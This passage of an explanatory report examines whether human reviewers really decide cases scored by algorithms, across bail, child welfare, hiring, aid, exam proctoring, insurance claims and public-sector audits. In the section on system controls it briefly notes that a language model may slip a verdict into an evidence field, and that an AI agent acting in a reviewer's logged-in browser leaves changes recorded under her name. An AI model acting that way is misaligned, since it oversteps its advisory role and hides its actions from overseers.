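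Along with the score, the screen showed the probability of removal, which was 14 per cent for a score of 15 and 48 per cent for a score of 20. Workers knew the scale was uneven, but they seem to have talked only about the score.

A second trial also had encouraging results. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) followed 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score with the usual records. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no sign that racial gaps had widened. Supervisors appear to have followed the ranking more closely than the Colorado teams did, so a score can help even when reviewers use it in different ways.

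### When decisions change but outcomes do not

AI tools have had less effect in courts. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds that they have changed bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows why a tool may achieve little even when it does influence judges.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results of a trial that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a random half of first hearings, court officers received risk scores for missing court and for new crime, a flag for violent crime, and a recommendation on bail. Their decisions moved somewhat towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45 per cent were free to leave without paying when the officer had the scores,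 compared with 58 per cent when the officer did not. Among all defendants, 28 per cent of those whose officer had the scores later faced new criminal allegations, compared with 27 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. First, the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants very well in Dane County. Second, bail seems to have made little difference. The researchers estimate that it would have changed the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants. If so, even a perfect score used by a perfect judge could not have improved outcomes much.

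A separate question is whether the judge's decisions became more accurate. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) analysed the trial's early data. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed an updated version, with 1,891 cases before a single judge. The 2024 analysis had to deal with missing information, because when a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have turned up without it. Nobody can therefore count how often bail was unnecessary.

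Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose two similar groups each have 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number, *T*, would turn up if released. In one group, the judge has no recommendation and releases 750 people, of whom 130 miss court and 620 turn up. In the other, the judge has the recommendation and releases 740, of whom 125 miss court and 615 turn up. The judge therefore imposes unnecessary bail on *T* − 620 people in the first group and *T* − 615 in the second. Because *T* is about the same in both groups, the recommendation must have led to five more unnecessary bail decisions. It also prevented five mistaken releases, so the total number of mistakes stayed the same.

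Ben-Michael and colleagues found much the same in the real data. The judge's decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendations in 30 per cent of cases when the judge could not see them and in about 24 per cent when the judge could. Accuracy did not improve significantly. In most of the remaining disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the algorithm, releasing 162 people for whom it had recommended cash bail. The judge set bail for 70 people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing.

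The algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. For missed court dates, the data support preferring the judge to the algorithm if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts, but this result is weak evidence about current models.

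Kentucky's judges responded more strongly when the legislature attached a recommendation to an existing risk label. Albright's explanation, that official advice protects judges from blame, may account for part of the difference. Neither case shows that more agreement with a score is an improvement. An institution should first ask whether the decision affects the outcome it cares about, and then it has to measure that outcome.

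### Biased advice, with the reasons on show

People often expect a reviewer to catch a model that discriminates. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or loan, and earned more money by choosing applicants who performed well. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

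A third of the participants worked without AI. The rest saw a recommendation, given as an overall grade for each applicant, and a rationale that graded each characteristic separately. One model ignored gender and nationality. The other strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans, and the screen showed this. In one example, two plus signs appeared beside "Male" and two minus signs beside "Female". The researchers also warned participants that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate.

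The professionals followed the fair and biased models equally often. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the biased model they discriminated against women. The biased model also shifted their choices against Italians.

Participants did this while paying fairly little attention to the advice. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the model. A person making the choices would hardly notice a shift from 50 to 55 per cent, but over 10,000 choices it would change about 500 results. Reviewers can therefore pass on a model's bias even if they regularly overrule the model.

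Gaudeul and colleagues describe this reluctance as algorithm aversion. The experiment cannot establish algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because no group received the same advice from a person, and participants might have ignored a colleague just as often. It does show that participants would have been better off financially if they had used more of the advice, and that they still used enough of it to discriminate.

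In the same study, participants overruled the fair model selectively, partly to choose the kinds of applicants they had earlier said they preferred. But those preferences affected their choices no more with AI than without it, so the model had not made their prejudices worse. In interviews, several said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, which suggests that some of the correction has to come from the employer.

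University of Washington researchers found people more compliant than the European experiment did. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes their study, in which participants saw recommendations with varying degrees of racial bias and chose three of five candidates to interview. The participants' choices mirrored the bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had no merit-based reason to depart from the recommendations among those four. This may explain much of the contrast with the European experiment. Real shortlists also often contain several candidates who are about equally good.

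Experts can do better when given bad advice. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, doctors who saw mostly poor recommendations chose well far more often than the model did. They could compare the recommendations with a detailed patient record and their years of practice, while the hiring and banking professionals had only six facts about each person.

### Whether explanations reduce wrong agreement

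The European experiment suggests that a rationale may not stop people from following a bad model. The grades showed that gender had counted, yet people followed the model as often as one that ignored gender. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report a similar failure in another experiment, where people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it.

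The two meta-analyses reach different conclusions about explanations in general. The one from 2024 found that neither an explanation nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, and suggested that researchers spend less effort on both. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained itself. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as something to investigate further, because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Language models can also explain themselves in ordinary prose, which may be more useful than the charts and weights in older experiments.

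Even if the gain is real, it does not show that explanations reduce wrong agreement. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and compare a reviewer's decisions with and without its explanations:

| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Reviewer's correct decisions | 80 | 83 |

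An explanation can make a reviewer more accurate overall and also more likely to accept the model's mistakes. Any text that increases her trust in the model could have this effect if the model is usually right. An institution that wants reviewers to catch errors has to measure their accuracy separately on the cases the model got wrong, because those cases contribute little to average accuracy.

There is currently no good reason to assume that a rationale protects people from a wrong score. The rationales in the hiring experiment included no source material that participants could open or play. A rationale that points to a specific moment in a recording, such as minute 47, is more promising but needs to be tested separately.

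### Judging before seeing the score

A common remedy for anchoring is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score. This is a type of *cognitive forcing function*, a group of interface designs that Buçinca and colleagues studied in 2021. Ji explains that these designs are meant to reduce overreliance by prompting people to reflect more on the AI's output. A reviewer who has already written "no clear sign of help" has to notice if she changes her mind.

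In the radiology experiment, one group of 35 radiologists assessed each patient first without AI and then with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnoses. Another group assessed the same patients under different conditions at least two weeks apart, so that their memory of the first assessment would fade. Pooling the two groups, the researchers found that the AI still did harm when a radiologist had initially been confident that a condition was absent.

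Committing to a judgement first therefore did not stop radiologists from abandoning good judgements. This makes sense if their main error was counting the same evidence twice. Judging first can correct anchoring, which comes from starting in the wrong place. But someone who has formed her own view can still go wrong when she combines it with the score, and she may even be more confident in the result because she did her own work first.

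The Colorado teams heard the whole allegation before they looked up the score, so everyone knew the facts of the new report before discussing the number. The teams did well, but none of them saw the score first, so the trial cannot show whether the order helped.

Recording a first judgement also helps show the score's influence, whether or not it makes reviewers more accurate. If the exam reviewer writes down "certify" and then cancels after seeing 0.82, the testing organisation knows that the score changed her mind. If she records only a final decision, nobody can tell whether she would have cancelled without the score. The extra step takes time, though, and a reviewer with two minutes per file may enter a guess just to get to the next screen.

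### What a reviewer needs to add accuracy

A reviewer improves on the model only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Let *e* be the share of cases the model gets wrong, *c* the share of those mistakes that she corrects, and *r* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly reverses. She adds accuracy when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 sessions wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of its mistakes removes 30. If she also reverses 4 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, she adds 38 new ones, and the total rises from 50 to 58. She is fifteen times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one, but she would have to be more than 19 times as likely to reduce the total. If the model were wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, she would have to be more than 49 times as likely. Overrides based on a hunch are therefore less likely to reduce errors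 as models become more accurate.

Independent information is the surest way to meet that standard. A doctor's letter that the model never received can give the exam reviewer a strong reason to overrule a score, while a second look at the same video usually gives her a weak one. An institution can help by telling reviewers exactly what information the model used. The Colorado workers knew what the model's inputs were and that the new allegation was not among them.

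Time matters because reviewers need it to find independent information. The evidence for this is thinner, since neither the radiology experiment nor the Colorado trial varied how long people had. The Colorado workers made good decisions in minutes, but several of them reviewed each report, and the score summarized the family's history. An exam reviewer working alone may need longer just to clean up the audio. Extra time would probably help much less if reviewers spent it rereading a rationale.

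Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out, but they seldom do in the course of ordinary work. The European professionals complained that without such feedback they could not judge the AI's performance or their own, and they asked for better guidance on when to override. In the exam case, the reviewer learns of a wrongful cancellation only if the candidate appeals, and she never learns of the cheaters she certified because they have no reason to complain. Similarly, a lender learns which borrowers defaulted but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

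The institution has to create the missing feedback. It could send a random sample of decisions, including certifications, for a much more thorough second examination and tell reviewers the results. Cases with known answers, such as the planted alerts Duolingo uses, give faster feedback, but only on the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

Dividing the work differently may help too. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled separate parts of a task, although this is a correlation across experiments, not a controlled test. Exam software could ask the reviewer whose voice she hears at minute 47, and whether the words relate to the test, before asking what to do about a score of 0.82. Answering the first two questions would give her information the model did not have, and she would still make the decision.

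## How a system is built so that the model cannot decide

Even with good information and enough time, a reviewer cannot decide a case if the software has sent the refusal letter before she opens the file. Designers can prevent this by building controls into the software at each point where a score could turn into an outcome. Telling staff that "the model only advises" does not prevent it. This section describes the six main controls, all of which can be bypassed, in the order they apply to a case.

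### From the model to the queue

Designers can start by listing the fields that a model's output may contain and having the software reject anything else. For the exam session that scored 0.82, the output record might look like this:

```
case               S-20417
model version      4.1 (review threshold 0.60)
score              0.82
meaning of score   probability that somebody helped the candidate
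evidence           47:10  second voice on the microphone
                   31 looks away from the screen
                   hardest items answered faster than easy ones
not established    what the second voice says
created            12 Nov 2026, 09:14
```

The record has no field for "cancel" or "certify", so no other program can read a verdict from it and carry it out. But a program can still read the score, and a programmer may add a line of code that cancels every result above 0.60, thinking of it as a minor convenience. The software would then be making the decision that the format left out. A language model may also write "this result should be cancelled" in the evidence field. Designers can deal with the first problem by letting only the review screen read the score, and the second by limiting the evidence field to times and observations.

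The model's account should be able to read recordings and add output records, while only a reviewer's login can change the register of results that universities rely on. The institution should set this rule in the database rather than in the model's instructions, because a language model may fail to follow an instruction, but an account without permission cannot change the register whatever the model writes. Tiwari built CredWise, the experimental lending system, partly on this principle. Its component for answering questions about the loan portfolio can only read approved tables, and the software blocks commands that would delete data. That component passed all its tests, but there were only six.

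An intermediate program can defeat this control. Institutions often have software that moves data between systems, with broad permissions so that transfers don't fail. If it copies the model's output into the register, the effect is the same as if the model had permission to write there. An auditor can catch this by listing every change to the register made without a reviewer's login. An AI agent that works in the reviewer's browser while she is logged in is harder to catch, because its changes are recorded under her name.

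A flagged case should then wait in a queue until a named person settles it, and no outcome should take effect because time has run out. In Baum and Laux's terms, this keeps the reviewer at a gate. A manager with a backlog of 3,000 cases may add a rule that closes them after 30 days, which lets the software decide, or a button that approves fifty at once, which lets a reviewer sign off on cases without reviewing each one.

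Waiting for review can also do harm, so a queue keeps the decision with people only if those in it are no worse off while they wait, or if a person chose to make them wait. Suppose a welfare agency's fraud model suspends a payment until somebody has reviewed the case. The claimant loses her money on the day the model flags her, and a reviewer who clears her six weeks later has decided only when the loss ends. The agency could instead keep paying during the review and accept that some fraudulent claims will run a little longer.

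### At the reviewer's screen

When the reviewer opens the case, the form should have no option already selected. This is easy to arrange, but agreement is still the effective default if agreeing with the score takes one click while disagreeing opens a second form and needs a supervisor's approval. Both choices should take about the same effort.

For the same reason, the reviewer should have to give a reason whether she agrees with the score or overrides it. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit guidance, asks organisations to log each override and the reasons for it, and separately to log what reviewers considered when they made their final decisions. An institution that adopts only the first practice makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, which gives a tired reviewer a reason to accept the score.

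Reviewers who must give a reason for every decision may fall back on stock phrases. They can fill a text box with "Reviewed, agree with AI", a sentence pasted from the AI's rationale, or one that a language model drafted for them to sign. It helps to require at least one fact from the file that the reviewer found or checked herself. If half the reasons in a month have identical wording, somebody should look at how those cases were reviewed.

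In March 2025, Duolingo changed its guidelines for proctors, the staff who review exam recordings. *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) describes a model that analyses the rhythm of a candidate's typing to detect text copied from another source. The earlier guidelines told proctors to look for suspicious behaviour on the video and listed irregular typing as an example, so a proctor could confirm the model's alert by citing the same typing that had triggered it. The new guidelines removed irregular typing from the examples, added the presence of an outside resource, and told proctors not to uphold the alert if they saw nothing suspicious.

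The last control is a log of what the reviewer saw, when she saw it and what she decided. The decision record for the exam session might read:

```
case               S-20417
shown to reviewer  output record of 09:14, complete
opened             recording 46:30–48:00, played twice
reviewer           R. Haddad
decision           cancel result
reason             Second voice audible during a speaking task.
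                   Words unclear.
evidence against   No other person visible. Candidate does not
                   reply to the voice.
decided            12 Nov 2026, 10:02
```

When the candidate appeals, the second reviewer can see from the log that the first one cancelled the result without knowing what the voice said, and can start by cleaning up the audio. The log also preserves the score from that morning. If the supplier has since updated the model, running it again might give 0.64, and without the log nobody would know what score Haddad saw.

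Many logs would not support this, because they hold only a final status and a closing time. If reviewers share a login, the recorded name doesn't identify who reviewed the case. Even a detailed log can't show that anybody listened to a recording, because "played twice" means only that the audio ran. Managers who use the log to rank reviewers by speed will also encourage rubber-stamping, which the log was supposed to expose.

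### Cases that no one sees

Safeguards on human review protect only the people whose cases reach a reviewer. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, a model ranks them, and a recruiter reviews the top 50 on a well-designed screen, with written reasons and a full log. She rejects 40 of them. The model has rejected the other 950, and the log contains nothing about them because no person made a decision about them.

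In the exam case, a low score leads to a certificate, so the software's unseen mistakes harm universities and honest competitors more than the candidate. In hiring, lending and aid, a low score usually means the person gets nothing. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) states a rule for systems of this second kind. Its experimental model, which ranks households for humanitarian aid, "may build a queue for human review" but "may not reject anyone on its own".

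Software may bring a household to a reviewer's attention, but only a person may turn the household away. Nowak treats this rule as a hard constraint because of cases such as Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which governments' use of automated systems harmed people who had claimed benefits.

Nowak's own simulation shows how little the rule can achieve when money is short. Of its 400,000 invented households, 272,508 could not afford their basic needs. The software drew up aid plans for 109,650 of them, which used up the $12 million budget. It formally rejected nobody, but the other 162,858 households in need had no plan.

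The plans also missed many of the neediest households. Of the 1,000 that the model scored highest for need, only 384 got one. The software ranked possible plans by how much need each dollar would relieve, and it gave no extra weight to plans that helped more people. Large families cost more to support, so it tended to pass them over. One household ranked 281st for need and lacked 97 per cent of its basic monthly budget, but got nothing. Another ranked 221,544th, lacked 6 per cent, and was due to receive $5.90 a month.

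Even a careful reviewer of those plans would never see the household in 281st place. Nowak concludes that reviewers need to know what the queue is ordered by, and that an aid programme may need an explicit rule on fairness. The programme would also need someone to check the households below the cutoff. An official could receive a list of the neediest households without a plan, and have to either move money to them or sign a decision not to. Otherwise, the claim that the system never rejects anyone is true only because nobody calls it a rejection when these households are left without a plan.

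A quota can have the same effect. A later version of AllotNet can restrict aid to the 15 or 30 per cent of households with the highest need scores. Nowak tried this on survey data from a settlement for displaced people in Kismayo, Somalia, where 32 per cent of households fell into the survey's food-insecure categories. Even a perfect ranking with a 15 per cent quota could have reached at most

0.15 / 0.32 = 47 per cent

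of them. In the simulation, the quota left out 62 per cent of the food-insecure households and nearly half of the budget went unspent. Whoever chose 15 per cent had settled most of those cases before the model ranked anybody. Nowak says that a programme should set the quota from the local level of poverty.

These results come from simulations. Nobody has deployed AllotNet, and Nowak has not yet trained it on real people's judgements about who should get aid. The arithmetic does not depend on that, so any institution with more people in its queue than it can help will face the same problem.

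### Sampling what the model screened out

An institution that cannot review every low-scoring case can review a random sample. Suppose a benefits office screens out 20,000 claims a year and mixes a random 300 of them into the ordinary queue without their scores, so that reviewers cannot tell which they are. If the reviewers approve 6 of the 300, the best estimate is that 2 per cent of the screened-out claims, or about 400, deserved approval. If they approve none, the office can be about 95 per cent confident that the true share is below 1 per cent, which could still be nearly 200 claims.

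Reviewing a sample lets the office estimate how many claims were wrongly turned down, but it corrects only the claims in the sample. In the first example, about 394 people still have no benefit and do not know that a reviewer would have approved them. The office should decide beforehand what error rate would make it lower the threshold or reopen old claims. It should also sample extra claims from just below the threshold and from small groups, because 300 random claims may include only two or three from people with a rare disability.

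Sampling is easy to do badly. A team under pressure may pick short files, or let reviewers see the low score first, which makes them more likely to agree with it. Done properly, sampling can also provide information missing from CredWise's training data. A lender that approves a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise have refused can learn whether they repay, although it will lose money on some of those loans.

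### The Duolingo English Test

Duolingo runs an exam with several of these controls, and this description comes largely from the company. It says its software records each session, including sound, video and typing, and the candidate uploads the recording at the end. Software then checks more than 75 features of the candidate's behaviour and surroundings. Human proctors review the session, using the software's flags and their own judgement, and decide whether to certify the result. The process takes 48 hours.

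Belzak and colleagues, who all work for Duolingo, report that the typing model, at the threshold they used, flags about 1 per cent of candidates who were not copying. An alert has no effect unless a proctor accepts it. Borderline and complex cases go to a second review. Duolingo says it has three tiers of proctors, with senior staff in the third tier taking the most complex cases.

The most important feature of this design is that proctors see every session, whatever its score. Duolingo says proctors review sessions one at a time and can pause, slow down or speed up the recording. If Duolingo's account is right, its software certifies nobody by itself, unlike the software in the earlier exam example, which certified everyone below 0.60.

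But a proctor can open a session without watching much of it. The e-Assessment Association's *AI in Test Delivery*, a page about an award Duolingo won, describes reviewers concentrating on the moments the AI highlights "rather than watching hours of video". This is a sensible use of their time, but the AI's flags then determine what they watch, so they may miss both unflagged cheating and innocent explanations for flagged behavior. Duolingo could measure this by having some proctors watch whole sessions without flags and comparing their findings with those of proctors who use the flags.

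It is also unclear how many people review a typical session. TOEFL Resources, a blog, reports that Duolingo staff said in an online question session that about 90 per cent of tests are reviewed by one proctor and about 10 per cent by two. Duolingo has elsewhere advertised "multiple independent rounds" of review after the test. Both statements could be true if some of the rounds are automated, but a candidate might reasonably have assumed that several people would check her result.

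The software does act alone in one case. According to the same Duolingo page, the test stops immediately if the candidate opens another tab or toolbar. A stopped test is much less serious than an accusation of cheating, and waiting for a proctor would defeat the purpose. Still, Duolingo's statement that "humans always make the final decisions" is accurate only for completed tests.

The right to appeal depends on how Duolingo classifies the problem. *What are the consequences for violating the rules* separates "possible misconduct", where there is strong evidence that the candidate had help, from "rule violations", where the test environment may not have been secure. If Duolingo refuses a result for a rule violation, the candidate cannot appeal, but she can retake the test if she has attempts left. *The Duolingo English Test Responsible AI Standards* (Burstein, 2025) commits the company to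 an appeals process where it suspects cheating, and warns that its internal practice may sometimes differ from the standards.

The candidate with the noisy neighbour could fall on either side of that line. If a proctor recorded the second voice as a sign of an insecure room, the candidate would face a milder finding but have no chance to explain the radio. A retake may be enough for somebody with time to spare, but it would not help a candidate whose application was due that week.

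Duolingo has also tested its proctors by planting false alerts in their work, which tells outsiders more than a description of the process can.

### A lender's package and a state's paperwork

CredWise is more explicit about what the reviewer receives. Tiwari had the software assemble a package for one borrower from the 2018 test data. It contained the probability of default, the threshold, four factors that raised the risk, three that reduced it, two passages from the lending policy and four figures for context. The package keeps the model's evidence, the policy and the generated summary separate so that a reviewer can tell the bank's rules from what the software wrote about them.

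However, the package also contains a "predicted class", which for this borrower was default, and a risk level, which was high. The predicted class only shows which side of the 0.23 threshold the borrower is on. If the lender normally refuses people above the threshold, this amounts to a recommendation to refuse, even though the output has no field called "decision". The package also includes two probabilities, 0.90 before calibration and 0.61 after it. The higher figure is less reliable, and a reviewer who notices it first may start from it. It would be safer to log that figure without showing it to reviewers.

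Tiwari describes the package the reviewer receives in much more detail than the response she must return. The test showed that software could assemble the package, but it did not show that anyone made better decisions with it.

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), issued in June, focuses on responsibility and says little about screens. For each use of AI, an agency must record what people have to review, who may review it and who gives final approval. The reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me", before releasing anything.

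The record-keeping is lighter. Agencies need a review log only "if deemed appropriate", and in many cases an ordinary sign-off or a closed ticket is enough. This seems proportionate for the summary of an internal meeting, and the document's worked example is a low-risk, internal use. When a use is flagged as higher-risk, the document calls for more detailed requirements and concrete safeguards but leaves agencies to work out what those are. If an agency used the lighter approach for benefit claims, it would know that somebody had closed each ticket, but not what that person had looked at, if anything.

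Oregon also accepts sampling as sufficient review for repetitive work, such as using AI to read text from scanned documents. Sampling is reasonable for that step alone, because nobody can compare every page, but an error it misses can affect a higher-risk step later. For example, the software might misread an income of 1,250 as 7,250, and another program might then use that figure to score a benefit claim. The person reviewing the claim therefore needs to be able to open the scan and check the figure.

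### What the AI companies require of their customers

An institution that uses a commercial language model agrees to its supplier's rules, which often require human review. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including education, employment, credit, insurance, medicine and essential government services. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, revised in December 2024, bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk fields unless a human supervises them.

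Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 is more specific about the reviewer. In fields such as law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and academic testing, a qualified professional must review the model's output before it becomes final. But Anthropic said at the time that these requirements applied to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses, so a bank might argue that it is exempt if only its own staff see the model's output. All three companies revise their policies, so an institution has to check the version in force.

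The policies' terms "human review" and "human supervision" could cover anything from the exam reviewer with her recording to a clerk who approves fifty cases with one button. None of the policies requires the controls described above, such as a hold on the case or a stated reason for agreeing.

Rules that require human review are also hard for an AI supplier to enforce. The supplier can monitor the requests that reach its model and suspend a customer who breaks the rules, but it generally cannot see the review, which takes place in the customer's own software. If a lender requests the default risk of 10,000 applicants overnight, the request may look the same whether staff review the results carefully or the lender's software sends refusal letters automatically. The supplier could ask for sample decision records or an outside audit, at some cost to both sides. If the lender runs an openly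 available model on its own computers, the supplier cannot see the requests either.

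## How to test whether the reviewer really decides

An AI supplier usually cannot see whether its customers' staff review anything. The customer can, and so can an auditor with access to the customer's records. They have four main measures to choose from:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Whether reviewers ever go against the score | Whether they were right to, and how many errors they left |
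| Time per case | Files that nobody can have examined | What a reviewer did with the time |
| Agreement between reviewers | Decisions that depend on who gets the file | Mistakes that all the reviewers make |
| Planted cases | How often reviewers catch a known error | Kinds of error that nobody planted |

Planted cases take the most work and come closest to answering the question, but the cheaper measures can quickly expose the worst reviewing.

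### Override rates

If 35 of every 100 flags are wrong and reviewers reverse 2 of the 100, they catch at most 2 of the 35 errors, or about 6 per cent. The general rule is:

share of wrong flags caught ≤ override rate / share of flags that are wrong

If reviewers reverse 2 flags in every 100 and only 1 flag was wrong, they may have caught the error, but at least one reversal was a mistake. If many more flags were wrong, the same 2 per cent override rate would mean that reviewers missed most of the errors. The override rate therefore can't show whether reviewers intervene too much or too little unless we also know how often the model is wrong. Institutions that publish an override rate seldom publish the model's error rate with it.

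From 2014, Poland's job centres used a points system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that they did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, and that about half of the counsellors had never done so. A counsellor who wanted to change a profile had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it registered every change. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

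The labour ministry took the low rate as good news. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"), found that the ministry had relied on the absence of mass objections from staff instead of properly testing whether the tool measured what it was supposed to. The ministry acknowledged in its own documents that staff avoided making corrections. In a 2019 survey, only 18 per cent of staff said they had always corrected a result that seemed wrong, while 33 per cent had usually or always left it alone. The ministry tried to encourage corrections, partly by adding a list of ready-made justifications, and the researchers think corrections probably became more common in later years.

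The override rate also missed much of the influence that Polish staff did have. Counsellors chose which boxes to tick, and the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for some homeless people and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" for others. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes staff who worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. They could affect the results a good deal, in a way that left no record and that the unemployed person could not appeal. An auditor who read only the log of changes would have concluded that counsellors hardly affected the results. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after a constitutional court ruling against it.

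Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be abused again. Officers can raise the rating but keep it about 95 per cent of the time, officials said in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study for the same figure. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from that figure that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. Eticas also found that officers raised the rating less often when they felt overworked.

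According to an elDiario.es report in the AI Incident Database, Spain's Interior Ministry replied that the Eticas audit "lacks academic rigor" because it rested on 31 interviews when the police had made more than five million assessments. This is a fair criticism of the interviews, but it does not answer the point about the 95 per cent figure, which officials themselves have given. The ministry had turned down Eticas' offers to audit the system from the inside, so Eticas had little choice but to work from the outside.

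Neither side has shown how many of the ratings are wrong. According to the ministry, about 14 per cent of women whom VioGén rated as low risk have reported further harm. If officers had raised 5 per cent of those ratings, they could at best have picked out 5 of every 14 women who reported further harm. But harm after a low rating does not prove the rating wrong, because a low risk is still a risk, and police protection may have prevented harm in other cases. To find the error rate, researchers would need to have experts rate a sample of files without seeing VioGén's ratings, then compare the two. In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul after questions about the system's effectiveness (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

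Catalonia's prisons have a similar tool, RisCanvi, which rates the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Jordi Camps, a justice official there, told AlgorithmWatch that the staff who validate the ratings agree with them in at least 95 per cent of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). He said the result "guides the decision-making, but does not condition it". An outside researcher calculated from a 2014 official report that 82 per cent of the tool's predictions of reoffending had been wrong. If validators changed 5 of every 100 such predictions, they could have corrected at most 5 of the 82 wrong ones, again about 6 per cent. The tool has changed since 2014, so the calculation is only a rough guide to how it performs now. Euronews (2024) reported that a later audit found frontline staff confused about how the tool sets a risk level, which must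 make it hard for them to know when to disagree.

A single override rate for all cases can hide where reviewers use their judgement. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. An institution should therefore report overrides separately for each score band.

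### Seconds per case

A very short review time can prove that nobody examined a file. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on software used by Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. The software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments and picked out claims that did not match, without scoring them. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said rejecting fifty claims at once took about ten seconds.

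An average of 1.2 seconds per file could include a few careful reviews, but not many. If reading a file takes two minutes, the doctors could have read at most one file in a hundred, even if they spent no time on the rest. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each but more than 4,000 hours at two minutes each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody lost care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, which former Cigna doctors said were counts of denials. The executive who developed the system defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and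 confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed them.

The review times don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that Cigna had overturned about 80 per cent of the denials that its customers appealed. People with good cases are probably more likely to appeal, so that figure can't be applied to all denials. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a denial from this system. If both figures apply to the same denials, Cigna reversed 4 per cent of them on appeal and upheld 1 per cent, and nobody tested the other 95 per cent, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4 to 99 per cent.

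A long review time proves much less than a short one, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Review time is most informative when an auditor compares it with the minimum time the work requires. In December 2014, Polish profiling interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. That is enough time for a yes or no, but hardly enough for someone to explain why they struggle to find work. In the exam case, a reviewer who decides after 20 seconds cannot have listened to all of a 90-second clip.

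### Agreement between reviewers

If reviewers often disagree about the same file, the outcome depends partly on who reviews it. Duolingo studied this among its proctors and found small to moderate variation, similar to that among emergency nurses judging how ill patients are. Proctors agreed more often about cheating, which can lead to suspension from the test, than about breaches such as looking away too much. The variation also fell over time, by more than half on one measure for looking away. Duolingo thinks this was because it retrained proctors whose decisions were unusual, looked into any monthly rise in variation and introduced automated tools.

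A plain percentage of agreement can be flattering when most cases end the same way. Two proctors who each reject 5 per cent of sessions completely at random will still agree on

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent

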